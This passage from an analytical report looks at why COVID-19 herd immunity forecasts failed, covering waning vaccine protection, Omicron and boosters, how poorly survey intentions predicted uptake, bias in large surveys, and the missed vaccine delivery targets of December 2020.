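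Evidence of waning accumulated over the same summer and autumn. Researchers in Qatar, where more than 900,000 people had received two Pfizer-BioNTech doses, used national records to compare the vaccination status of people who tested positive with that of matched people who tested negative. The first row of the table below gives their results, as summarised in *A quick scoping review of the first year of vaccination*. The American rows come from *Durability of Protection Post–Primary COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States*, the rows for young adults from *Effectiveness and protection duration of Covid-19 vaccines and previous infection*, and the pooled estimate from the meta-analysis *SARS-CoV-2 vaccine effectiveness against infection, symptomatic and severe COVID-19*.

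| Population and vaccine | Outcome | Soon after the second dose | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar, Pfizer-BioNTech | Infection | 77.5% (month 1) | about 20% (months 5 to 7) |
| United States, Pfizer-BioNTech | Infection | 88% (month 1) | 71% (month 6 or later) |
| Young adults, Moderna | Infection | 88.9% | 58.3% (6 months) |
| Young adults, Pfizer-BioNTech | Infection | 80.2% | 49.2% (6 months) |
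| Pooled studies, several vaccines | Symptomatic illness | 94% (1 month) | 64% (4 months) |
| United States, Pfizer-BioNTech, second dose from 27 February 2021 | Hospital admission | 92% (month 1) | 84% (month 5 or later) |

All the estimates fall, but by different amounts. The pooled figure for four months is very uncertain, with an interval from 24 to 100%. A modest fall in effectiveness can mean a large rise in infections among the vaccinated. When effectiveness drops from 88% to 71%, a vaccinated person's risk rises from 12% to 29% of an unvaccinated person's, so infections among the vaccinated more than double.

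Data from Israel allowed a cleaner comparison, between people vaccinated at different times. *Waning Immunity after the BNT162b2 Vaccine in Israel* (Goldberg et al., 2021) examined infections between 11 and 31 July, when Delta was already dominant. Among people aged 60 and over, those who had completed the primary series in January were 1.6 times as likely to test positive as those who had completed it in March. The gap was about the same in younger adults. Delta could not explain the difference, because everyone in the comparison had received the same vaccine and faced the same variant in the same weeks.

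### Severe disease

Protection against severe disease generally lasted longer than protection against infection. In Qatar, effectiveness against hospital admission and death hardly changed for six months after the second dose, while effectiveness against infection fell sharply. A likely reason is that severe illness takes days to develop, which gives immune memory time to respond. Blocking infection may also require higher antibody levels.

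Protection against severe disease also declined over time, though the evidence is less uniform than people often suggest. Among the Americans in the last row of the table, effectiveness against infection fell from 89% to 84%, so protection against hospital admission had declined at least as much. Goldberg and colleagues also found that the over-60s who had completed their doses earliest had 1.8 times the rate of severe disease of people vaccinated in March, although the interval ran from 1.1 to 2.9. The evidence is firmer on how much protection remained. At 84%, a vaccinated person still had about a sixth of an unvaccinated person's risk of hospital admission. Two doses therefore still gave patients most of the benefit expected from the trials, even when they no longer provided what the herd immunity forecast required.

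### Could biased comparisons explain the decline?

Once vaccination was open to everyone, researchers could no longer assign it at random, and vaccinated people differed from unvaccinated people. Some of those differences can make a vaccine's protection seem to wane when it has not.

Differences in testing can bias estimates of vaccine effectiveness. If vaccinated people skip tests because they feel safe or have only a mild cold, their infections go uncounted and the vaccine looks more effective than it is. The vaccine can also look less effective than it is if vaccinated people are more cautious and get tested even for mild symptoms. The Qatari design reduces this bias by comparing only people who took a test, but does not remove it, because vaccinated and unvaccinated people may take tests for different reasons.

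The more serious objection to the evidence for waning is that unrecorded infections can make a vaccine's effectiveness appear to fall. Unvaccinated people catch the virus more often, and many never learn they had it. As more of them become immune, their rate of new infection falls towards that of the vaccinated, which lowers the measured effectiveness. Suppose a vaccine permanently prevents 80% of infections. If 40% of the unvaccinated and 10% of the vaccinated acquire full immunity from unrecorded infections, the measured effectiveness drops from 80% to 70% without any waning.

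A bias of that size could explain much of the smallest declines but not of the largest. For it to explain the whole fall in Qatar, from 77.5% to 20%, about 72% of the unvaccinated would have to have gained full immunity from unrecorded infections while none of the vaccinated did. For the American decline from 88% to 71%, the share would be 59%. Neither share is plausible over half a year. The study of young adults allowed for missing records of past infection, and its results barely changed. The decline became steeper when the study left out people vaccinated before 31 March 2021, who had qualified early and may have been unusual in their health or exposure.

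The Israeli comparison shows waning without relying on unvaccinated people. Those who got vaccinated in January may have differed from those who waited until March, but a similar gap between the two groups appeared in each age group. Together, the studies show that protection against infection fell substantially within about six months. The exact amount remains uncertain, and the 20% figure from Qatar is probably too low to apply elsewhere.

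### Omicron and the case for boosters

Omicron reduced protection further, and much faster. *Covid-19 Vaccine Effectiveness against the Omicron (B.1.1.529) Variant* (Andrews et al., 2022) compared the vaccination status of 886,774 people in England with symptomatic Omicron infections, 204,154 with Delta and about 1.6 million who had symptoms but tested negative. Two Pfizer-BioNTech doses were 65.5% effective against symptomatic Omicron after two to four weeks and 8.8% effective after 25 weeks or more. Two doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, which Britain had used widely, had no detectable effect after 20 weeks.

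The same study's results for Delta help separate the effect of the variant from the effect of time. Two Pfizer-BioNTech doses were about 91% effective against Delta at first and about 63% after 25 weeks. Waning alone therefore lowered effectiveness by 28 percentage points, and the change of variant alone lowered it by about 25. Together they removed nearly all the protection against symptoms. Most people who had completed the primary series in the spring of 2021 had not had a recent dose when Omicron arrived, so both losses applied to them.

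The scientific case for boosters rested first on data from Israel's Delta wave. *Protection of BNT162b2 Vaccine Booster against Covid-19 in Israel* (Bar-On et al., 2021) covered about 1.1 million people aged 60 and over who had received their second dose at least five months earlier. From 12 days after a booster, the rate of confirmed infection was 11 times lower than in people who had not had one, and the rate of severe illness was almost 20 times lower. People who had just had a booster may have been more cautious or tested less, but these differences are unlikely to produce ratios that large, especially for severe illness, which is hard to overlook.

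In England, a Pfizer-BioNTech booster after two doses of the same vaccine raised effectiveness against symptomatic Omicron to 67.2% at two to four weeks, but this fell to 45.7% at ten weeks or more. The argument for a booster was strong for older people, because their risk was high enough that even a small loss of protection against severe disease would mean many hospital admissions. It was weaker for healthy young adults, who had a low risk of severe disease and gained only a few months of better protection against infection. Boosters could reduce the size of a wave if people took them shortly before it arrived, but they could not restore the original plan, in which a population would complete one course of vaccination and stay above the threshold.

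### Was the shortfall foreseeable?

The main gaps in the evidence were public before most Americans could get a dose. FDA's two briefings described them, and members of the agency's advisory committee wanted data on waning protection, transmission and asymptomatic infection, according to the minutes of their 17 December 2020 meeting. People were also known to catch the seasonal coronaviruses repeatedly, which made lasting protection against infection the less likely outcome.

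The trials were also unlikely to show in time whether protection waned. Moderna planned to follow participants for about two years, but expected many of them, including the quarter who were healthcare workers, to ask which injection they had received so that they could get vaccinated if it was the placebo. By 26 March 2021, 28,964 of the 30,415 participants knew. There was little ethical alternative to telling them, but doing so ended the randomised comparison after about five months, before Delta spread in the United States. Efficacy in the final analysis was 93.2%, close to the original 94.1%, but this was an average over the whole period and could hide a decline that began near the end.

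How fast protection would fade was harder to foresee. Truszkowska and colleagues, who designed their model in the summer of 2021, assumed that full protection would last eight months and then disappear over the next six. The antibody studies they relied on gave only a minimum duration, and they acknowledged that early data from Israel and Qatar suggested a shorter one, so they also ran the model with six and ten months. The American booster plan of August 2021 likewise set the third dose eight months after the second. Specialists were still misjudging the pace that August, so a forecaster in December 2020 had little chance of getting it right.

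The strongest defence of the forecasts is that nobody in December 2020 could have calculated that one variant would roughly double R0 within seven months, or that another would cut the effectiveness of two recent doses against symptoms by about a quarter within a year. The FDA had warned of a more infectious virus and of mutations in the spike protein, but not when they would appear or how large their effects would be. If the virus had stayed as it was in 2020, and protection had lasted as well as it did in Moderna's trial, 80% coverage might have been just enough.

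This defence excuses the forecasters for not knowing the numbers, but not for being confident in a date. For herd immunity to hold through the end of 2021, the vaccines had to reduce transmission strongly, their protection had to last, and no variant could undo either. Suppose a forecaster had given each condition a two-in-three chance, which would have been generous for the second. If the three were independent, the chance that all of them held was about 30%, before accounting for how many people would agree to be vaccinated.

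## What surveys said people would do, and what they did

Forecasters judged how many people would take a vaccine mainly from opinion polls. The 2020 polls were discouraging. In September, barely half of American adults said they would get vaccinated, but by mid-December 2021 about 85% had taken at least one dose. Polls were a poorer guide to later doses, and two of the largest surveys of 2021 were badly wrong even about how many people had already had a first dose.

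### From a poll to a coverage assumption

The simplest way to estimate future vaccine coverage from a poll is to assume that everyone who answers "definitely" or "probably" will get vaccinated, and to compare their share with the herd immunity threshold. Mundell and Foster (2020), in *Number of americans willing to get COVID-19 vaccine continues to rise*, reported that acceptance had climbed from about 50% in the summer to more than 60% in polls by Gallup, Pew and the health-policy organisation KFF. One of those polls found 73% acceptance, which they noted was approaching the scientists' threshold.

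The polls covered only adults, however, and 73% of American adults is 57% of the population. To reach Fauci's 75 to 80% of the population with adults alone, 97 to 103% of adults would have had to take the vaccine. Even if adults had matched the most favourable poll, the country would have reached his threshold only if most children took the vaccine too, and in December 2020 regulators had not authorised one for anyone under 16.

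The result also depended on when pollsters asked the question and how they phrased it. The table draws on three Pew Research Center reports, *U.S. Public Now Divided Over Whether To Get COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020), *Intent to Get a COVID-19 Vaccine Rises to 60%* (2020) and *Growing Share of Americans Say They Plan To Get a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021); KFF's December poll (2020); and a survey of 13,426 people in 19 countries by Lazarus, Ratzan and colleagues (2020).

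| Survey | Date | Willing | Who counted as willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | April–May 2020 | 72% | "Definitely" or "probably", if a vaccine were available today |
| Lazarus and colleagues | June 2020 | 71.5% | "Very" or "somewhat" likely |
| Pew | September 2020 | 51% | As in Pew's first survey |
| KFF | September 2020 | 63% | "Definitely" or "probably", if free and judged safe by scientists |
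| Pew | November 2020 | 60% | As in Pew's first survey |
| KFF | December 2020 | 71% | As in KFF's first survey |
| Pew | February 2021 | 69% | Already had a dose (19%) or planned to |

In September 2020, the share of people willing to be vaccinated was 12 points higher in KFF's survey than in Pew's. Wording probably explains part of the gap. KFF asked people to suppose that scientists had found the vaccine safe, which many of them doubted. In Pew's September survey, 77% thought the country would probably approve a vaccine before anyone fully understood its safety and effectiveness. KFF later compared five polls from late 2020 and found that the unwilling share ranged from 26% to 39%. In the poll where 26% were unwilling, another 27% were unsure.

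International figures varied even more. Lazarus and colleagues found acceptance of almost 90% in China and less than 55% in Russia. In India they found 74.5%, while a second global survey found 90.7%, and *Exploratory study of the global intent to accept COVID-19 vaccinations* could not establish whether opinion or wording caused the difference. A later meta-analysis, *Mapping the Prevalence of COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance*, put the worldwide average at 66%, but results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any one country.

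In Pew's polls, which kept the same question wording, willingness to be vaccinated fell by 21 points in four months, during a dispute over whether politics was rushing the approval, and then recovered after the trial results. By early April 2021, about three quarters of adults in one tracking poll had taken a dose or were likely to, according to Langer Research Associates' *SEAN COVID-19 Survey Summary* (2021). On CDC's count, 67% of adults had a first dose by 4 July and 84.7% by mid-December, which is higher than any American figure in the table. Used as a forecast, the polls of autumn 2020 would have underestimated how many adults got a first dose.

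### The same people, months later

Several teams surveyed the same people again to find out who had changed their minds, which national totals cannot show. KFF (2021) re-invited 1,009 adults from a January 2021 survey, and 878 answered again in June. Of those who had planned to get vaccinated as soon as possible, 92% had taken at least one dose, compared with 54% of those who had wanted to "wait and see" and 24% of those who had said they would get vaccinated only if required or would definitely not. The last two groups had only 242 and 168 members, with margins of error of 8 and 10 points.

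The other studies grouped people slightly differently. Smith, Sim and colleagues (2023), in *Psychosocial factors affecting COVID-19 vaccine uptake in the UK*, asked for a score from 0 to 10 and counted 8 or more as "very likely" and 2 or less as "very unlikely". Maciuszek, Polak and Stasiuk (2022), in *Declared Intention (Not) to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19, and Actual Behavior*, followed an online panel in Poland. Two further American studies are *Longitudinal assessment of COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, which used a national panel, and *Changing Attitudes toward the COVID-19 Vaccine among North Carolina Participants*. The three right-hand columns show the share of each group that later had a vaccine.

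| Study | First and second survey | People followed | Willing | Unsure or waiting | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, United States | January and June 2021 | 878 of 1,009 re-invited | 92% | 54% | 24% |
| *Longitudinal assessment*, United States | April 2021 and February 2022 | 843 of 1,189 | 96% | 57% | 28% |
| *Changing Attitudes*, North Carolina | December 2020–January 2021 and May 2021 | 18,874 of 20,232 | 99% | 80% | 53% |
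| Smith and colleagues, United Kingdom | January and October 2021 | 1,148 of 1,500 | 99.9% | 86% | 40% |
| Maciuszek and colleagues, Poland | February and August 2021 | 918 of 1,391 | about 96% | about 52% | about 21% |

Nearly everyone who planned to get vaccinated did, and so did many of the others. In the British cohort, 848 people had said they were very likely to get vaccinated, and 1,030 did. In the Polish cohort, 404 had been willing, and 567 got vaccinated. Poland's leaders had hoped to vaccinate up to 80% of the population, while a poll in November 2020 had found only 36% willing. The cohort's vaccination rate, 62%, was between the two, but the people who stayed in the cohort were not closely representative of the country, since 61% were women and nearly half had degrees. The shift was similar in Japan, where people were much more hesitant at first. *The Impact of Priority Settings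 at the Start of COVID-19 Mass Vaccination* reported that 51% of 13,555 people wanted to wait and see in February 2021, and that about 90% of the whole group had taken two or more doses a year later.

In the North Carolina study, 99% of those who had said they were willing to take a vaccine did so, compared with only 53% of those who had said no. The study concluded that initial intent did not correlate with uptake, but these figures show that it did. Intention predicted fairly well which people would get vaccinated first, but it predicted the total poorly because so many of those who had hesitated later got vaccinated.

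KFF asked people who had changed their minds why they got vaccinated. About a quarter said they had seen friends, relatives or others take the vaccine without serious side effects. Relatives had persuaded 17%, and doctors about 10%. Some of the most resistant got vaccinated because they wanted to travel or needed a dose for work. Most of these influences did not exist in January, when few people knew anyone who had been vaccinated, so respondents could hardly have taken them into account.

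Forecasts based on these surveys depended heavily on how the forecaster treated the "wait and see" group. In KFF's main January poll, 47% of adults had already had a dose or wanted one as soon as possible, and another 31% wanted to wait, according to its webinar slides (2021). Counting only the first group gives a forecast of 47%, and adding everyone in the second gives 78%. The outcome in June was between the two, at 68% in KFF's follow-up, but by December coverage had passed 78%.

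### The people who kept refusing

The share of firm refusers changed much less. In KFF's polls, 15% of adults said in December 2020 that they would "definitely not" take the vaccine, and 13% said so in January 2021. In the follow-up, the "only if required" and "definitely not" groups together had 168 people in January and 161 in June.

The group's size stayed stable partly because new members replaced those who left. About a quarter of the January group had taken a dose by June, while about 6% of all adults had gone from being eager or waiting to being reluctant, often because of reports of side effects. YubaNet (2020) reported that 21% of adults in Pew's November 2020 survey did not intend to get vaccinated and were "pretty certain" that more information would not change their minds. Thirteen months later only about 15% of adults had no dose, so some of those who were "pretty certain" must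 also have taken one.

By the autumn of 2021, few unvaccinated people were still undecided. Smith and colleagues found 90 people without a dose in October, of whom 61 were very unlikely to get one, including 48 who chose the lowest score on the scale. The American national panel showed a similar pattern. Of the people still waiting in April 2021, 57% got vaccinated within ten months, about the same share as KFF had found after only five months among those waiting in January. The more easily persuaded had probably already been vaccinated by April.

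### How far can the follow-up studies be trusted?

In most of these studies, between an eighth and a third of participants dropped out, and they differed from those who stayed. In Britain, they were eleven years younger on average and had been less willing to be vaccinated, with a mean score of 7.7 against 8.3. The true vaccination rate was therefore probably below the 92% that Smith and colleagues found.

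The vaccination rate among the 352 people who dropped out is unlikely to have been low enough to reverse the result. In January, 74% of the original 1,500 respondents, or about 1,110 people, said they were likely to take a vaccine. By October, 1,058 of those still in the study had taken one. If 52 of the dropouts (15%) had also taken one, the number vaccinated would have equalled the number who had said they were likely to.

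All five studies also relied on people to report their own vaccination status. Some may have claimed a dose they had not taken, since refusing had become embarrassing in many circles. KFF's total of 68% in June was close to CDC's 67% for 4 July, which provides a rough check on its results. There is no similar check for the smaller cohorts.

A willing person may also be unable to get a dose. *Trajectory of COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy Over Time*, which followed 3,439 of 4,654 Americans, found that 71% of Hispanic adults and 69% of non-Hispanic White adults were willing to be vaccinated at the start. At the follow-up, before everyone was eligible, 31% of the Hispanic group and 51% of the White group had received a dose. Differences in age, occupation and access could produce such a gap, and a question about intention would not measure them.

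### Which answers should count as yes?

Researchers have since tried to improve the measure. In *Discrimination of a single-item scale to measure intention*, Sim, Smith and colleagues (2025) used data from 1,119 people in the British cohort to find the best dividing line on the scale from 0 to 10. If one person later got vaccinated and another did not, there was about a 96% chance that the first had given the higher score. The best dividing line was 8, and all but one of the 850 people who scored 8 or higher took a vaccine.

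Scores below 8 were much less informative. Of the 269 people who gave one, 185 (69%) also took a vaccine, including 54 of the 63 who had chosen the midpoint and 14 of the 47 who had chosen zero. A forecaster who counted only scores of 8 or more would have predicted 76% coverage in the whole group, when actual coverage was 92%. The cutoff that best separated people who took a vaccine from those who didn't was therefore a poor one for forecasting coverage. Getting the total right would have required a cutoff of 3, which gives 1,025 predicted vaccinations against 1,034 actual ones, but nobody could have known that in January.

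Sim and colleagues warn that the scale needs testing in other populations and with other vaccines. Recent work also still has the older problems of recruitment and dropout. Rune, Devonald and Keech (2026), in *Have you done your research?*, recruited 405 Australians online in 2021, partly through Facebook advertisements, and only 190 completed the second survey. Those 190 had been more willing to be vaccinated at the start than those who dropped out. Trust in sources of information explained 55% of the variation in intention, and use of the same sources explained 30%. These results help to explain why people's intentions differ, but such a sample cannot support an estimate of national coverage.

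### Why the 2009 influenza pandemic pointed the other way

In most research on health behaviour, fewer people act than intend to. In *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine*, Liao, Cowling and colleagues (2011) cited a review in which about 47% of people who intended to act did not. The gap was larger in their own study. In January 2010 they interviewed 1,433 adults in Hong Kong who had not taken the new H1N1 vaccine, and two months later reached 896 of them again. Of these, 67 (7%) had said they were likely or certain to take it, but only 7 (0.8%) had done so.

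These figures exaggerate the shortfall somewhat, because Liao and colleagues left out the 5% of people who already had the vaccine. Including them, about 12% of adults had taken it or meant to, and about 6% eventually got it. The fall from earlier expectations was much larger. In July 2009, 45% of 301 Hong Kong respondents had been highly likely to take a free vaccine. That spring, more than 65% of respondents in the Netherlands had intended to get vaccinated, but by the time vaccines were available, only 10 to 15% of respondents in France and Turkey planned to take one.

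Hong Kong's epidemic peaked in September 2009 and had died down by early November, but the general public could not get the vaccine until 26 January 2010. Most adults had to pay for it, and the government left the decision to them. Newspapers had also just linked the vaccine to a case of paralysis and a stillbirth, although health agencies presented convincing evidence against both links. By contrast, COVID-19 vaccines arrived during the worst wave so far, and governments offered them free and urged every adult to take one. A forecaster in December 2020 could have seen these differences and had good reason not to expect a repeat of 2009 for the first dose.

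By the time of the later boosters, conditions had become more like those of 2009. In Pew's September 2020 survey, 70% of the people who planned to take a vaccine, or about 36% of all adults, thought that needing one every year or so would make no difference to them. By May 2023, 56.4 million Americans of all ages had taken the updated booster, so at most 22% of adults had. Pew had asked only whether needing a yearly dose would put people off the first one, which is easier to answer than whether they would keep coming back. Smith and colleagues found in October 2021 that 73% of their participants were very likely to take a booster, but most had not yet been offered one.

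### How 250,000 answers a week gave the wrong result

Polls of intention could be wrong because people changed their minds, but asking people whether they have already been vaccinated should avoid that problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys that did this with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose. Delphi-Facebook, which recruited Facebook users, had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 in each round, and a panel run by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000.

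By mid-May 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey overstated vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points compared with the CDC's count, and the Household Pulse survey overstated it by 14. The Axios-Ipsos panel was 4.2 points too high, and its margin of error had included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The CDC's count also has errors, but Bradley and colleagues reached the same conclusions after allowing for errors of 5% and 10% in it.

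A margin of error shows only how much a result might vary by chance if the sample were random. For 250,000 random answers it would be about 0.2 points. If vaccinated people are more likely to respond, collecting more answers in the same way makes the margin smaller and leaves the error where it was. Bradley and colleagues separate the error into three parts:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the population, n is the number of responses, and σ is the spread of the answers, which is greatest when half the population is vaccinated. ρ is the correlation between being vaccinated and being in the sample. It is almost zero in a truly random sample of a large population.

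If 60% of 255 million adults have had a dose and 250,000 respond, the square root is about 32 and σ is 0.49, so a correlation of only 0.011 produces an error of 17 points. A survey that finds 77% when the true figure is 60% has recruited vaccinated people at a little over twice the rate of unvaccinated people. A random sample of eight people would typically be about as far off. Bradley and colleagues calculated that Delphi-Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses in April 2021 were as informative as fewer than ten random ones.

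The small panel did better mainly because of how Ipsos recruited it. Ipsos picked addresses at random, wrote to them by post, and supplied tablets and internet access to people who had none. Household Pulse could contact only the 81% or so of households for which the Census Bureau had a mobile number or email address. Delphi-Facebook did not adjust for education or race, and people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of adults. Household Pulse adjusted for both, but its estimates were still far too high, perhaps because it missed rural people or Republicans. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos round using only age and gender, much as Delphi-Facebook did, the estimate was 2 points too high, while Delphi-Facebook's was 11 points too high in the same period.

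Bradley and colleagues checked three other small surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure, so a small survey is not necessarily accurate. Delphi-Facebook's organisers had cautioned against relying on its totals and recommended it for comparisons between places and over time. But Bradley and colleagues found that it also overstated the rise in uptake. Its ranking of the states barely agreed with the CDC's in March, though the agreement was much better by May.

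The same bias probably affected questions about whether people intended to get vaccinated, for which no official count exists. At the end of March, the two large surveys differed by an average of 8.5 points on the share of each state's adults who were willing to take a vaccine. If willing people were also more likely to answer polls in 2020, true willingness was lower than the published figures, and the later rise to 85% was larger than it seems.

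### Children and places

Polls of adults left out about 74 million American children, whose parents had to decide for them. Of the 270.2 million people who had received at least one dose by May 2023, about 238 million were adults (92.3% of all adults) and about 32 million were children (43% of all children). The gap is partly because the United States had no vaccine for children under five until June 2022. But many vaccinated adults evidently did not get their children vaccinated.

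National averages also hid where refusal would be concentrated, and early polls drew attention to race when party would matter more. The most striking gap in Pew's September 2020 poll was between Black adults, 32% of whom were willing to be vaccinated, and White adults, at 52%. By February 2021, 61% of Black adults had received a dose or planned to get one, and racial differences had generally narrowed, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans had grown from 14 points to 27. In KFF's December 2020 poll, 25% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats said they would definitely refuse. Rural residents were among the most hesitant groups, at 35%.

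Neither small national polls nor large surveys could reliably map vaccine uptake by state and county. A national poll of 1,000 people includes hardly anyone from an average county and only about 20 people from an average state, which gives a state estimate a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The large surveys had enough respondents but were too biased. In March 2021, Delphi-Facebook overestimated uptake by state by 16 percentage points, and Household Pulse overestimated it by 9.

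The gap between the parties was wide enough to determine whether a community could reach the vaccination threshold. Suppose the adults in one community answered KFF's December poll as Democrats did, and those in another answered as Republicans did. If all adults got vaccinated except those who chose "only if required" or "definitely not", and no children did, about 70% of the first community and 51% of the second would be vaccinated. Even with the favourable inputs that put the threshold at 70%, the first community would only just reach it, and the second could still have a large epidemic.

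## Delivery targets checked against records of doses given

Willingness to be vaccinated began to limit American coverage only in about April 2021. Before then, coverage depended on how many doses manufacturers could make and clinics could give. In December 2020, officials greatly overestimated both. The federal government aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of that month, but the CDC recorded only about 2.8 million. Production caught up within a few months, and the next administration easily met its first target.

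### Following a dose from contract to injection

The December target came from Operation Warp Speed, through which the US defence and health departments paid companies to develop and make vaccines. The programme's goal was 300 million doses by January 2021 (Craven, 2021, *GAO*). When it launched in May 2020, its scientific head, Moncef Slaoui, expected "a few hundred million doses" by the end of the year. John Avellanet, a consultant on drug manufacturing, called that "a fantasy" in NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall*.

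Pfizer and Moderna's contracts required them to deliver much less, 55 million doses by the end of December, according to a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. That was enough to give two doses to about 27 million people, so a target of 20 million people could be met even if deliveries fell short by about a quarter.

The numbers in the table shrink at each step. The contract figure comes from NPR, the allocation from Talking Points Memo's *Operation Warp Speed Set To Miss Initial COVID Vaccine Distribution Goal* (2020), and the last two rows from CDC data quoted by HSToday (2021).

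| Step | Doses | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Programme's goal | 300 million | By January 2021 |
| Due from Pfizer and Moderna under contract | 55 million | By the end of December 2020 |
| Allocated to states as first doses | 20 million | Expected by the end of December |
| Shipped | 12.4 million | By 30 December |
| Recorded as given, first doses | 2.8 million | By 30 December |

Production fell short first. Pfizer's contract projected 40 million doses by the end of the year, and in late summer the company expected to make 50 million. As late as 10 November, the health secretary, Alex Azar, said on television that Pfizer would deliver about 20 million doses a month, starting that month. In mid-November Pfizer told the government that it would not reach 40 million. It cut its estimate to 22 million in early December, then to 18 million, and finally released 16 million. Pfizer blamed a slow build-up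 of raw materials and a trial result that came later than planned.

Azar's mistake resulted partly from how the government had bought the vaccine. GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) explains that Pfizer took no federal money for development, and that the government agreed to pay only for authorised doses, on delivery. This protected taxpayers if the vaccine failed, but it also meant that officials had no right to station staff in Pfizer's plants, a right they had with the other five companies in the programme. The contract also described its delivery dates as estimates. Azar's deputy chief of staff, Paul Mango, told NPR that "the truth was being concealed from us". Pfizer denied this and said that in November the states had received planning numbers based on 22.5 million of its doses.

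The next problem arose when federal officials divided the supply among 64 states, territories and cities. GAO had figures for 55 of them. Second-week allocations of Pfizer's vaccine were more than 25% smaller than first-week allocations in 51 of the 55, and those of Moderna's were about 65% smaller in 54. General Gustave Perna, the programme's chief operating officer, apologised to the governors on 19 December. He had given them planning numbers based on forecasts, but fewer doses than forecast had been ready for release after quality checks.

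Clinics then had to use the doses that arrived, often without knowing in advance how many to expect. Pfizer shipped its vaccine in lots of 1,170 doses, which suited large hospitals better than rural clinics. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), Pfizer's vaccine needed storage between −80°C and −60°C and lasted only five days in an ordinary refrigerator, while Moderna's lasted 30.

States had little money to prepare. CDC had made about $340 million available to them, but it did not plan to award $140 million of that until 15 December, the day after the first injection. The initial contracts with vaccine companies were worth $12.8 billion, nearly forty times as much. President Trump signed a law with at least $4.5 billion for state and local distribution on 27 December, too late to affect the year-end count. Some clinics also kept shorter holiday hours, according to Axios' *U.S.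 set to end 2020 with just over 3 million vaccine doses* (2020). Michigan Public's *U.S. Likely Will Miss Goal Of Vaccinating 20 Million* (2020) reports that seven sites in one Florida county offered 300 doses each without appointments, and people camped out for hours to get a dose.

### How "vaccinated" became "allocated"

On 2 December Slaoui was "confident" that the government could vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the month. Three weeks later, Perna told reporters that the government had allocated 15.5 million doses and would reach 20 million by the new year. Deliveries would continue into the first week of January, so an allocated dose could still be in a warehouse. Slaoui now said that the commitment had been to make doses available, and that the government had met it. He conceded that the government had not met its objective for injections, Talking Points Memo reported.

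The target as originally worded was missed by 17.2 million people. Of the doses needed to meet it, 7.6 million had not shipped by 30 December, and another 9.6 million had shipped but were not recorded as given. Some of those 9.6 million were missing because of a reporting delay, which Perna put at 72 to 96 hours. Axios' *Fauci* gave the count on 28 December as 2.1 million, so it was rising by about 350,000 a day. At that rate, four days of missing reports would add about 1.4 million people, for a total of roughly 4 million. Some of the remaining doses had only just left the warehouse.

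More than half of the gap therefore consisted of doses that had been shipped but not recorded as given. If Pfizer had delivered the other 24 million doses on time, many of them would probably have sat in freezers too, since clinics had recorded using less than a quarter of what they had been sent. Slaoui thought that on-time delivery could have immunised millions of people a few weeks earlier. COVID-19 killed 243,000 Americans between December and February, and earlier vaccination would have mattered most in nursing homes.

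### Did planners ignore the 2009 influenza vaccine?

In 2009 the US government bought and distributed millions of doses of H1N1 influenza vaccine, but GAO found that the vaccine was not widely available when the public expected it, and that this damaged the government's credibility. In September 2020 GAO urged the health department to set a timetable for a national COVID-19 vaccine distribution plan.

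The delays in 2009 could not show how late the next pandemic vaccine would be, but they were reason enough not to treat on-time delivery as the most likely outcome. Planners could have pointed out that mRNA vaccines removed one cause of delay, because they can be made without growing the virus, which had grown slowly in the hens' eggs used to make most of the 2009 vaccine. Companies still had to find raw materials, install equipment, train staff and pass quality checks at a scale nobody had attempted with this type of vaccine.

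The people in charge knew that deliveries might be delayed. "The absence of issues is the miracle", Slaoui told NPR, and he said that the programme had needed aggressive timelines even though it might not meet them. Officials also told GAO that supply projections are inherently uncertain beyond about three weeks, but the public promise made on 2 December extended more than four weeks ahead. They announced an ambitious schedule as though it were the expected one, and gave the states no lower figure to plan with.

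### The reversal in spring 2021

Before taking office, Joe Biden set a target of 100 million doses in his first 100 days. The country reached it around 19 March, about six weeks early. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that people were at first unsure whether he could meet the target, but that it proved easy to achieve. Supply helps explain why, since the target required 7 million doses a week and manufacturers had released an average of 8 million a week between December and mid-February. From 22 February to 29 March they released 24 million a week. By 27 March, clinics had given 82% of all the doses delivered since December.

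The supply shortfall was mainly a delay. Pfizer finished delivering the doses due on 27 November about seven weeks late, in mid-January, but by mid-July it had released all 300 million doses it owed, ahead of its end-of-July deadline.

Demand soon began to limit how many doses were given. Biden directed the states to open vaccination to every adult by 19 April. The number given peaked at more than 3 million a day in mid-April and had dropped to around a million by early June, although there was plenty of vaccine.

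Biden's goal of giving 70% of adults at least one dose by 4 July meant reaching about 181 million people, and the country fell about 8 million short. Federal officials had expected 400 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna by the end of May, enough for 200 million people, plus 87 million doses of the one-dose Janssen vaccine. The Janssen vaccine had manufacturing problems, and in April regulators recommended pausing its use while they investigated rare blood clots. But the Pfizer and Moderna doses alone could have covered the target, even allowing for the roughly 9 million children who had also had a dose. The country passed 70% on 2 August, four weeks late, and reached 73% by 25 August.

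Refusal is one possible reason too few people came forward by July. Some willing people may also have lacked transport, time off work or a nearby clinic, which cannot be seen in a national count of doses. The winter shortage may also have slowed later demand, because many hesitant people waited to see how friends and relatives fared after vaccination, and the shortage made that wait longer. A few weeks' delay in supply could therefore account for part of the four-week miss in July.

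### England's targets and the UK inquiry

England's programme met all its major targets up to July 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022). Two of the main targets were to offer a first dose to nine priority groups by 15 April and to all adults by 19 July. These were easier to meet because they counted offers, even if many people declined. But the government also met its target of vaccinating two thirds of adults by 19 July.

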